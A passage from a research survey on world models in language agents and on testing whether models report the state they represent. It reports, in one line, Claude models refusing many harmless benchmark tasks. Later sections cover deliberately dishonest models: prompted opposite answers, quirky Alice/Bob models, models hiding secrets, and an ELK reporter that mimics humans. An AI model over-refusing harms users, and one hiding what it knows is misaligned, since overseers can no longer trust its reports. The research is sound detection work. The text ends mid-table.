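A language model whose training includes the true states of a simulated world can learn to report the state when prompted, without a probe.

### Naming the pieces in a chess game

Toshniwal (2022) first tried this with chess in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*. A small language model, trained from scratch, processed games written as lists of squares. The notation "f1b5" means that the piece on f1 moves to b5, but it does not show that the piece is a bishop. The model has to infer this from earlier moves, much as Othello-GPT had to infer the colours of the discs.

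This notation lets a researcher test the model directly. If a list of moves ends with "f1", the model predicts the square that the piece on f1 will move to. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts a square that no bishop could reach, this suggests that the model has lost track of the piece. But the mistake could also come from a poor grasp of the rules, so Toshniwal added a way to test only whether the model can locate a piece. In the training games, Toshniwal put a letter for the type of piece before a random 15% or 25% of moves, so that "g1f3" sometimes became "N g1f3", with N for knight. The lists of moves in the test had no such letters, but a researcher could add "N" to the end of a list, and the model would then predict the square of a knight.

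The letters give the model no new information about the board, since anyone who has followed the moves already knows that a knight stands on g1. They only state a fact that the model would otherwise have to infer. How much this helped depended on the number of training games:

| Training games | Perplexity, moves only | Perplexity, with letters | Legal destinations, moves only | Legal destinations, with letters | Piece located correctly, with letters |
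|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 | 74.0% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 100.0% |

Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next move. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely moves. The other columns come from 1,000 positions, each at least 51 moves into a game.

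The letters helped a great deal with 15,000 games, but with 200,000 the model learned nearly as much from the moves alone, so the extra information about the state mainly made up for a shortage of data. With the smallest training set, 168 in every 1,000 predictions from the model trained on moves alone were moves that the piece could never make. Adding the letters cut this to 20, but moves that passed through another piece rose from 48 to 58, so the letters helped the model with the fact they gave and not with combining the positions of several pieces.

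### Beaker states as a second task

Toshniwal then turned to Alchemy, the world of coloured liquids. The baseline was BART, trained as Li, Nye and Andreas had trained it, to write the next instruction. Toshniwal compared it with two versions that also received the true state during training:

- *State as a second task.* The model learned both to write the next instruction and to describe what every beaker now held. Training minimised p × L_state + (1 − p) × L_next, where each L is the error on one task and p sets the balance between them.
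- *State added at random.* The model had a single task, but in a random share of the examples it had to describe the beakers before it wrote the instruction.

A special marker came before every description. To read the state after training, a researcher gives the model this marker and compares the probabilities it assigns to the 210 possible contents of each beaker.

| Training | Whole states correct | Beakers correct | Perplexity | Valid next instruction |
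|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.6% | 75.0% | 2.98 | 48% |
| State as a second task | 57.8% | 92.2% | 2.91 | 70% |
| State added at random | 49.3% | 90.1% | 2.91 | 74% |

The jump in whole states from 7.6% to 57.8% exaggerates the effect of training on states, because the lower figure comes from a linear probe and the higher one from a whole network trained to write states. A full BART decoder had already recovered 53.5% of states from a model that never trained on them, so most of the jump could come from a more powerful way of reading the state.

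The last column is better evidence that the training changed how the model uses the state. In each of 100 situations, Toshniwal took the instruction that the model ranked most likely out of 100 candidates and checked whether it was possible. Random choice succeeds about 46% of the time, so the baseline's 48% is no better than chance, while both models trained on states did much better. The baseline's failure is surprising because splicing a different beaker description into BART's activations had changed the instructions it generated. That experiment used instructions made from templates, which may have been easier for the model.

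Both methods need the true state of the world during training, which ordinary text does not include. As a substitute, Toshniwal used an automatic system that marks which words refer to the same person or thing. Although the system makes mistakes, GPT-2 did better on a test of filling in missing words after training on text with these marks.

### GPT-4 in place of the simulator

A language model can also act as the simulator by predicting the state of the world, or the next observation, after a given action. This task is called *next-state prediction*. PIGLeT's dynamics model did this for a few objects at a time. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could do it for a whole text game.

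"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" tested GPT-4 on 31 small text games about science and everyday tasks. Each game was modified to output its state in JSON, a structured text format, listing every object with its properties and location. GPT-4 received the complete state, an action and, in most tests, a description of the game's rules, and had to write the next state. Because it was given the whole state, it did not have to remember anything or infer what was hidden, so the test covers only the transition function of a POMDP.

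The study separates *action-driven* changes from *environment-driven* ones. If a player turns on a tap above a cup, the tap's "on" property becomes true, which is an action-driven change. The cup then fills with water, which is an environment-driven change because the player has done nothing to the cup. In the best conditions, GPT-4 got 77.1% of action-driven changes and 49.7% of environment-driven changes right. When it had to predict both in one step, its best score was 59.9%. Without the rules, it got at most 24.4% of environment-driven changes right.

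These figures cover only cases in which something changed. When nothing changed, GPT-4 made many mistakes if it had to copy out the entire state. Writing only the differences raised its accuracy on unchanged environments from 62% to 94%, but usually made it slightly less accurate on changes caused by actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* recommends full states for small worlds and differences for web pages, where a click may change only a few items in a long document.

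GPT-4 handled most true-or-false properties well. It erred mainly on properties that need arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture. On a sample from five games, four of the researchers averaged 80% and GPT-4 averaged 49%. But GPT-4 had done worst on these five games, and the researchers had chosen cases to balance its successes and failures. The comparison shows that people can do the task, but it does not measure the usual gap between people and GPT-4.

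### How errors build up

A simulator has to work for many steps, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If every step is right with probability q, and errors at different steps are independent, the probability of n correct steps in a row is

qⁿ

GPT-4's best score on whole transitions was 59.9%. At that accuracy per step, about six runs in a thousand would still be correct after ten steps (0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). At 99% per step, about 90% of runs would be correct after ten steps and about 37% after a hundred.

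Errors are unlikely to be exactly independent. One wrong fact can cause others. For example, a model that wrongly predicts that a tap is off may then predict that the cup under it stays empty. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult situations, which would leave more runs without any error than the formula predicts. The calculation for GPT-4 also assumes that something changes at every step, and steps without a change are easier to predict. Researchers therefore have to test a model over many steps to learn how it behaves on long runs.

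*From Word to World* (Li and colleagues, December 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on recordings of GPT-4o acting in several text environments. The recordings included 40,000 playthroughs each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model learned to predict the environment's next reply from the earlier actions and replies. One of the paper's two measures, *exact match*, is the share of single predictions in which both the text and the task-completion signal are identical to the real ones.

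For the longer test, an agent carries out a task inside the trained model, which simulates the environment. The researchers then repeat the agent's actions in the real environment. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. A ratio near 1 means that actions chosen in the model succeed about as often as those chosen in the real environment.

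| Environment | Exact match, best large model with three examples | Exact match, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Average consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Training on real playthroughs clearly worked, and in the household and science worlds errors had little chance to build up. Some of the trained models' advantage over the large models probably comes from learning the exact wording of the replies. GPT-5 matched only 9% of TextWorld's replies without examples but 44% with three, and three examples can teach a model much more about a game's phrasing than about its rules.

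The TextWorld result also shows why exact match is a harsh measure. Nearly three in ten of the trained model's replies failed to match the game's exactly, yet plans made inside the model usually worked in the real game. One reason is that the game can describe the same state in several ways. Another is partial observability, since the researchers gave the model a full description of the starting state in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld but not in TextWorld. When a player opens a box whose contents no text has revealed, even a model with a perfect belief state cannot determine what the game will print.

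In WebShop, the trained model had to invent search results, which vary too much to predict. With GPT-4o as the agent, the consistency ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when the run started from real search results. The model was also a less accurate simulator for weaker agents, because it was trained on recordings of GPT-4o, which rarely covered the unusual actions those agents took. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, training on recordings from four different agents raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81.

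### Matching text, matching facts or leading to the same action

A prediction can be good enough even if it differs from the real text, and useless even if it closely resembles it. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the second case with two kinds of damaged WebShop page. One kind lacked several products that the agent did not need, while the other lacked only the product it was about to choose. Only the second kind would change what the agent does next, so a useful measure should give it the lower score.

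| Measure | Unneeded products missing | Needed product missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Effect on the next action | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Exact match rejected both pages. Word overlap and the GPT-4o judge both preferred the page without the needed product, because it had lost less text. The measure in the last row is Huang and colleagues' own. It uses a fixed reference agent and the action a that came next in the recording, and computes

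R = −|ℓ(a | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a | h, s)|

Here h is the history, s the real page, ŝ the predicted page, and ℓ the average log-probability per token that the reference agent assigns to the action. R is 0 when both pages make the right action equally likely, and falls when the predicted page makes it less likely or more likely than the real page does. The table shows R converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues then trained Li and colleagues' WebShop model further, with this measure as the reward. They took the tasks that an agent could complete in the real shop and measured the share it also completed when it planned inside the model. This share rose from 35% to 48% for a small agent, Qwen3-8B, but only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5.

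This standard is sensible for a simulator that will train or test agents, but it is a weak test of whether a model gets the state of the world right, because a prediction can be wrong about everything the agent ignores and still get a perfect score.

In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the facts stated in the predicted and real texts. A program extracts statements such as "the apple is in the fridge" from each text and computes F1, which penalises missing and false facts. Two differently worded descriptions of the same kitchen can therefore both count as correct. The researchers also have the model summarise the state as a list of facts, and they score that list against the simulator's record of the facts needed to produce the next observation.

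The researchers trained models in two ways. In the *leaky* design, the model writes the list but can still use the full history when it predicts the next observation. In the *strict* design, it has to discard the history once it has written the list:

ŝₜ ~ p(· | hₜ)

ŝₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | ŝₜ, aₜ)

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The model first writes a list ŝₜ from the history hₜ, then updates the list for the action aₜ, and finally predicts the observation ôₜ₊₁ from the updated list and the action. A strict model can use only the updated list and the action to make this prediction. If two histories lead to the same list but should lead to different observations after the same action, a strict model can't get both right, so accurate predictions are evidence that the list contains the information it needs. A leaky model can also use the history, so it can predict accurately even if the list is almost empty.

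The largest model tested in TextWorld had 32 billion parameters. Its leaky and strict versions predicted observations that depended on at least four facts about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.71. The scores for their lists differed more, at 0.43 and 0.53. The gap widened over longer runs. After nine steps, the lists of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.11 in the leaky version and 0.21 in the strict one.

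An accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence about a model's written account of the world if the model can predict correctly without using that account. Even the strict lists were far from complete. The strict test also doesn't check for facts that will matter only later, because predicting the next observation does not require them. For example, a list could leave out the key in a closed box without affecting predictions until someone opens the box.

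### GlobeBench: one step after a long history

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest current test of next-state prediction. Its 1,632 tasks cover code, business software, games (including TextWorld), mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each task, a model receives a series of earlier actions and replies, then one final action, and must predict the environment's response. The researchers got the correct answer by running the final action in the real environment.

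Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the complete previous state, but a model in GlobeBench has to reconstruct the state from the history. In one game, players could craft only a limited number of items, and earlier turns had used up the quota. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed, but the game did not allow it. The prediction made sense for that action alone but did not account for a limit from eleven turns earlier.

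Answers are scored on their facts, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. A program accepts harmless differences, such as a different order of fields, and a language model judges answers that the program cannot settle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 20 models with 49.57%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.13% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.35%. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

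The Claude scores need adjusting because safeguards against cyberattacks caused several Claude models to refuse many harmless tasks, and the benchmark counts refusals as failures. Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks and got about 45% of the rest right. That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score, because the tasks Opus 5.5 answered may have been easier or harder than average.

Saban and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how far the effects of the final action spread:

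| What the final action changes | Average success, 20 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% |
| One thing that the action names | 27.1% |
| Several things that it names | 27.5% |
| At least one thing that it does not name | 5.1% |

The last row covers changes that have to spread to dependent objects. GPT-6 Astra scored 34.3% there, far above the next best model's 8.4%. The pattern resembles GPT-4's trouble with the cup under the tap. But nearly all the tasks in that row are long artificial audits, in which a model has to work through hundreds of earlier steps and get every value right. The 5.1% may therefore reflect the tasks' length as much as the spread of the effects, and Saban and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two.

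In one such audit, the model has to work out which requests a system should allow. The answer depends on a hidden number that earlier actions set or change 49 times and that never appears in the text. Formulas given 720 turns before the final action convert this number into the facts that decide a request, such as how much each sponsor's vote counts. On the first request, GPT-6 Astra correctly computed the hidden number as 89. Grok 4.6 got the state wrong, computing 262, and so denied a request that the system allowed, even though it applied the rules correctly to that value.

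How far back the deciding event is in the text does not seem to be the main reason models fail. Average success was 42.3% when the event was at most 40 turns back and 11.4% when it was further back, but this gap disappeared in a comparison of tasks built from the same template. Models could also recall an unchanged fact from far back about as well as from nearby. The comparison includes few very long tasks, so distance may still matter in those.

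Most of the 631 unsolved tasks are also long audits. Their answers come from running programs, which makes them more reliable than answers written by hand. Six people together checked the quality of 80 tasks, but few of these were long audits, so the hardest part of the benchmark has had the least human checking.

Models trained for prediction did not do well on GlobeBench. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on more than 10 million recordings of agents using terminals, websites, phones and other software. They reported better results than leading general models on their own benchmark, where a language model judges each prediction on five qualities, including realism. The smaller of their two models scored only 14.46% on GlobeBench and came fifteenth. These results do not contradict each other, because GlobeBench used newer general models and different tasks, but they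 show how much a ranking can depend on the test. In GlobeBench, a realistic reply with one wrong number fails.

### Keeping a world running

Each GlobeBench task requires a single prediction, so the benchmark cannot show how a model's mistakes build up. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested longer runs. In one part of its benchmark, a model predicts how a small world will develop, and a program compares each changed field and its new value with the simulator's result. The model receives the exact rules in some runs and only a prose description of the processes in others.

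With the exact rules, the average F1 fell from 0.68 at the start of a run to 0.44 at the end. With descriptions only, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Chen and colleagues take the second result as a sign that models rely on written rules and have not mastered how the world works. But descriptions that omit the numbers may not contain enough information to predict exact values. The models were better at predicting which rules would take effect, with F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.50.

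Feedback made a large difference in another set of runs, where the model chose an action, predicted what would happen, and then received the true changes before its next turn. With descriptions only, F1 now stayed almost level, going from 0.43 to 0.39. But F1 averaged only about 0.15 for predictions 48 time units ahead. Real feedback keeps errors from building up, as real search results did in WebShop, but it doesn't enable a model to predict far ahead.

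In the other part of the benchmark, the model runs the world itself. It receives a story in instalments and uses software tools to record every event in the world state. In one example, a courier carries a card to a gate, and a guard uses the card to open it. A model could set the gate to "open" and reach the correct final state even if the guard never received the card. Chen and colleagues therefore also check whether the necessary events happened, in the right order and for the right reasons.

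Models did better at including events than at connecting them. Qwen 3.8 Max, the best of the eight tested, met 81% of the requirements for events and other contents of the world, and 74% of those for order, timing and cause. The other seven met about 69–75% and 51–63%, respectively. When models received only a map and had to create the objects and rules themselves, causal links were the hardest part, with an average score of 36%, compared with 68% when the benchmark supplied everything. These scores depend partly on a language model that matches the recorded events to the story. GPT-6 Astra, the leader on GlobeBench, was not tested.

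## Testing whether a model reports the state it represents

When a language model describes a simulated world incorrectly, it may have lost track of what happened, or its activations may represent the correct state even though its answer contradicts it. Comparing the answer with the simulator's record can't distinguish these cases, because the answer is wrong in both. To tell them apart, a researcher also needs to know what state the model represents.

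### Truthful answers and honest answers

Suppose a box holds a key and someone asks a model what is in it. The true state, the state that the model represents and the model's answer can agree or disagree in five ways:

| The box holds | The model represents | The model answers | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a key | a key | "a key" | yes | yes |
| a key | a key | "nothing" | no | no |
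| a key | nothing | "nothing" | no | yes |
| a key | nothing | "a key" | yes | no |
| a key | nothing | "a sandwich" | no | no |

Evans, in a call for research proposals, describes an AI system as *truthful* to the degree that it avoids false statements, and as *honest* if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest. When a model represents the contents of an unopened box as unknown, "I don't know" is both truthful and honest. Answering "a key" would be dishonest even if the box contained one.

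It is less clear what it means for a language model to believe something. Evans asks whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would answer "yes" and a layperson "no". *Still no lie detector for LLMs* treats whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question, and lists unreliable self-reports among the obstacles to measuring those beliefs.

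Researchers can measure both truthfulness and honesty in a simulated world. Truthfulness is the share of the model's answers that match the simulator's record, and honesty is the share that match what a probe reads from the model's activations. The honesty figure can be wrong because the probe may miss a fact that the model represents or compute one that the model doesn't.

### Questioning an agent that was only exploring

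In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) tested what an agent remembers about a room when it hasn't been trained to remember. The agent explored an L-shaped 3D room with objects of 50 shapes and 10 colours. It earned a reward of 1 for each object it visited, and once it had visited them all, it could earn the rewards again. Like the 2017 agent that learned words by finding objects, it used an LSTM to keep a running summary, hₜ, of what it had seen.

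At the end of each episode, a second network started from hₜ, read a question such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?" and gave a one-word answer. The simulator supplied the correct answers for training this network. A *stop gradient* kept this training from changing the agent. If hₜ did not contain the chair's colour, the second network could only guess.

The researchers compared three agents. One trained on reward alone. The second, CPC|A, also learned to tell the view it would really have several steps later from views taken from other episodes. The third, SimCore, learned to generate the later view pixel by pixel. There were two controls: an answering network paired with an agent that received only blank images, and an agent without the stop gradient, which could learn from the questions. Accuracy in per cent on six of the nine types of question, and on all of them together,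 was:

| Agent | Shape of the red object | Colour of the chair | Is there a cushion? | Number of blue objects | As many red as blue? | Colour of the chair near the table | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 4 | 10 | 63 | 24 | 49 | 9 | 29 |
| Reward only | 4 | 10 | 54 | 38 | 53 | 9 | 31 |
| CPC\|A | 6 | 8 | 64 | 39 | 50 | 10 | 32 |
| SimCore | 72 | 81 | 72 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
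| No stop gradient | 96 | 81 | 60 | 57 | 51 | 72 | 63 |

All the agents that could see explored well and visited every object more than once, so they had all seen the evidence. Only SimCore's memory contained the colours and shapes in a form that the answering network could use. Enlarging the answering network, to as many as 12 layers, improved SimCore's score, but no size of network could get the answers from the reward-only agent. CPC|A's failure is harder to explain, since it also learned to predict. It could probably tell its own room from another by a few conspicuous features, whereas SimCore had to draw the next view, which requires the details of each object.

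SimCore did little better than the blank-image control at comparing two counts, so there is hardly any evidence that its memory supports such comparisons. Das and colleagues also withheld some combinations of colour and shape from the answering network's training. The network did well above chance on these combinations, though worse than on familiar ones. The ranking of the agents stayed the same in a DeepMind Lab room with the same training settings.

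This experiment compares the represented state with the true one. It doesn't test whether the agent is honest, because the answers come from a separate network. When that network gives the wrong colour, the agent may have stored the wrong colour, or it may have stored the right one and the network decoded it incorrectly. A correct answer also doesn't show whether the agent ever uses the fact.

### Making an agent act on its own report

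An explanation can be accurate without being *faithful*, which means describing what produces the agent's behaviour. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) makes this criticism of decoders, networks that translate an agent's internal state into words or labels. An ordinary decoder shows what information is in the agent's memory, but its output does not affect what the agent does next.

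Their test takes place in a 3D building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with an identical duck. Each duck has one of four nonsense tags, such as "dax" or "gavagai", which the agent can read only by entering the room and looking at the duck. The agent starts in the centre, receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai", and earns a reward for touching the right duck. It then returns to the centre for another instruction. Between instructions, the simulator has a 10% chance of shuffling the tags. The agent does best if it remembers which tag is where and revises its belief when it finds the wrong duck.

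A decoder turns the agent's memory mₜ into a message zₜ about where the tags are, either as four labels or as a sentence such as "The dax is in the red room." The researchers trained it on the true locations. They then measured two kinds of faithfulness:

- *Correlational faithfulness* is the degree to which the agent's behaviour fits its message. If the message places the dax in the red room, does the agent go there to find it?
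- *Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which the behaviour follows a message that the researcher has changed. If the researcher replaces "red" with "blue", does the agent go to the blue room?

An ordinary decoder can do well on the first measure but can't pass the second, since the agent never receives the message. Feeding the message back to the agent as an input hardly helps. The memory already contains everything in the message, so training doesn't reward the agent for using it.

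*Causal self-talk* gives it a reason. During training, the researchers keep the current message but reset the memory to its state at the start of the episode, m₀. The new memory is then

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, m₀)

where xₜ₊₁ is the next observation. An agent that had found the dax in the red room no longer has any memory of it, so it has to learn to use the message. In one version of the method, the agent learns to do this by reinforcement learning after real resets. In the other two, the resets happen only in replayed experience, and the agent learns to recover either the memory or the behaviour that it would have had without the reset.

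All these agents earned similar rewards, and their messages matched their behaviour about as well as an ordinary decoder's did. They differed when the researchers inserted a message naming a random room. With the four-label messages, all three versions of causal self-talk made the agent much more likely to go to the named room, while the two ordinary decoders had little or no effect. With sentences, reinforcement learning worked best, recovering the behaviour worked moderately well, and recovering the memory either failed or disrupted training. Inserting the true locations also helped agents earn more reward when the tags changed after every instruction.

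A causally faithful message can still be false. If the simulator has shuffled the tags and the agent has not noticed, it may report the old room and go there, which is the honest mistake in the third row of the key table. The test is also limited because, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, they had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a message, so each message had to contain everything the agent needed. This shows that the agent can act on its message when it has no other information to use, but not that the message guides it when its memory is intact. They also point out that a message trained to earn reward may be faithful only because, in this task, an accurate message is also the most useful one.

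### Reading the facts when the answer is wrong

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) deliberately made a language model give wrong answers and compared those answers with facts read from its activations. Each passage describes a small, static world by giving two people's countries, occupations and favourite foods. The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

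A *propositional probe* first looks for the parts of a fact. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", simple linear probes find two names and two occupations in the activations. The harder step is to find out which belong together. The activations for "Greg" and "nurse" share a component that marks them as a pair, and the researchers measure how well two words match on it with

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

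Here zₛ and zₜ are the activations for the two words, U picks out 50 of the 5,120 available directions, and S weights each one. The probe assigns each occupation, country and food to the name with the highest d. When the researchers swapped this component between two names, the model swapped its answers about who lived where, so the component affects what the model does.

They trained the probes only on passages made from simple templates. The tests also used versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories, and Spanish translations of those stories. In one attack, the passage came after the instruction "Always answer the opposite." In another, the researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages. The percentages of passages with all six facts right were:

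| Passages | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 | 97 |
| Stories | 93 | 55 |
| Spanish stories | 40 | 26 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 7 | 98 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 4 | 55 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 6 | 24 |
| Spanish stories, trained to answer wrongly | 0 | 9 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probe. The probe was less accurate than the model's normal answers, though its mistakes were usually small. On the English stories, the average overlap between the probe's facts and the true facts (the number in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.90, which suggests that a typical error involved only one fact. Training the model to answer wrongly lowered the probe's overlap on Spanish stories from 0.78 to 0.68, while the overlap for the model's answers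 was zero.

These results are good evidence that the model still represented the passage correctly, but weaker evidence about what happens when it answers. The probe reads activations at the words of the passage, and in a left-to-right model like Tulu these cannot depend on a question that comes later. A model told to give opposite answers is also following an instruction, and it has to understand the passage to do so.

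The test for gender bias is more revealing because the bias can affect either what the model represents or what it reports. A passage might make clear that the CEO is a woman and the nurse is a man. If the model says that the CEO is a man, it may have paired "CEO" with "male" as it read, or it may have paired the words correctly and then given the stereotyped answer. The probe was much less biased than the answers but still showed some bias, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias affects both stages. In the terms used for the key, some wrong answers are dishonest and others are honest mistakes.

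The method is still far from recovering the state of a text game. When a passage had three people, the measure d did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and no test included events that change a fact.

### The diamond and the camera

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, want such tests for cases in which nobody can check a model's answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. But under some plans, a robber may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video will still look good. The system must represent the replacement or tampering in some form to predict the video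 correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

The vault reverses the partial observability of a text game, in which the experimenter has the full state and the model receives only part of it. Here the person has only the video, while the model may represent much more.

An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions, and train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the system represents into human terms. For example, if the system records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether the diamond is in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that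 answer. The two differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when an honest answer is needed. Any mistakes in the human answers used for training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce them.

Christiano proposed a way to study this problem with existing models in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Researchers train a model to answer some questions honestly, then test it on others whose answers they know but did not use in training. In his main example, the model translates between languages and also answers questions about the text. Evans describes a version in which a model plays the board game Go while it learns to answer questions in English. The researchers leave some kinds of question, such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead, out of its honesty training. They may still train the model to give plausible and coherent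 answers to these, so that the honest answer is not the only fluent one it can produce. A text game would also suit this experiment, because the simulator could supply the answers to any held-out questions.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* is a thought experiment that sets the problem in a fully known world, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The AI system learns to represent every cell on a board of 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰. A person sees only a 1,000 × 1,000 picture, in which each point shows how many cells are on in a 10⁷ × 10⁷ square. The person thinks in terms of "still life", which does not change, "soup", which changes chaotically, and "gliders", small patterns that travel across the board.

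Suppose some soup could keep the number of live cells in each square constant, so that it looked like still life to the person. A direct translator would call it soup, but a system that first converted the board into the person's picture would call it still life. The post argues that training may favour the second method because it is simpler. The system already has to learn how the board works and how people interpret the picture, so it needs to learn almost nothing more to use this method.

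One tempting remedy is to require a translation C that stays consistent over time:

P(C(s′)) = C(P′(s′))

Here s′ is the true board, P′ advances it by the real rules, and P advances the person's simplified version by the person's rules. Translating and then predicting should give the same result as predicting and then translating. But a translation that describes every board as empty also satisfies this equation, because an empty board stays empty. So the test also needs the true facts, which a simulator can supply but the vault's owner doesn't have.

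### Alice, Bob and measured recovery

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) give the clearest measurements of how much knowledge a probe can recover from a model that gives wrong answers. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

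The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. This reproduces the ambiguity in the vault, since a probe that does well on Alice's questions may have learned to read either the truth or what the model is about to say. On Bob's questions, the model's answer differs from the truth, so the test can show which of the two the probe learned to read.

They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The share of the knowledge recovered is

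(AUROC − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested it on the hardest quarter in Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

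That average combines very different results. The same method recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. Results also varied by layer, with probes on the middle layers usually matching the truth and those on later layers sometimes matching the model's output instead.

One of the unsupervised methods looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. It needs almost no correct answers, which should be an advantage when people can't provide them. It recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. Their best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

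Unlike a simulated world, these tasks don't require the model to update a state or remember earlier events. Each question stands alone, and most concern arithmetic, geography or the tone of a review. The researchers also built in the dishonesty, which is triggered by a name in the prompt. A model might treat Bob's answers as an accurate portrayal of someone who makes mistakes, much as a reader can say where Sally will look for the milk while knowing that it has moved. The 75% figure shows that probes can work on questions they weren't trained on, but it doesn't predict how well they would detect a lie about a hidden object.

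### Secrets and boxes

Some newer studies avoid the uncertainty about what a model represents by training a particular piece of knowledge into it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. Methods that used only the model's text could recover the word, as could methods that examined its activations.

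A later set of models is closer to the dishonest answer about the key. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write replies that fit a female user but to deny knowing the user's gender. The replies show that the model uses the fact it denies knowing. The methods that worked best in all three of the study's settings needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the first words of a response and let the model continue, and the continuation revealed the secret.

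*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of training an outside decoder. *MechELK* (2026) combines a search for relevant activations with a causal check, and reports finding the hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. In both, as with the secret words, the knowledge does not have to change as events unfold.

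The boxes task has a changing state that researchers know completely, but it complicates comparing a model's answer with a stored belief. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, like the smaller CodeLlama, does not represent the contents of all seven boxes at the last word before its answer. If the model collects the facts about Box 3 only when asked about it, it may have no earlier belief about that box for the answer to contradict. A test of honesty would then have to read the activations after the question, and only for that box's contents.

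## How learning with a known world differs from learning from text alone

To check whether a model is honest, researchers need a record of what is true, which ordinary text doesn't provide. With such a record, they can also train the model on it, which changes what the model learns. The table below compares cases by what the learner receives, how researchers use the recorded state, and where the language comes from. The last row describes ordinary text-only training.

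| Case | What the learner receives | Use of the recorded state | Source of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | Short stories and questions | Labels | A simple grammar |
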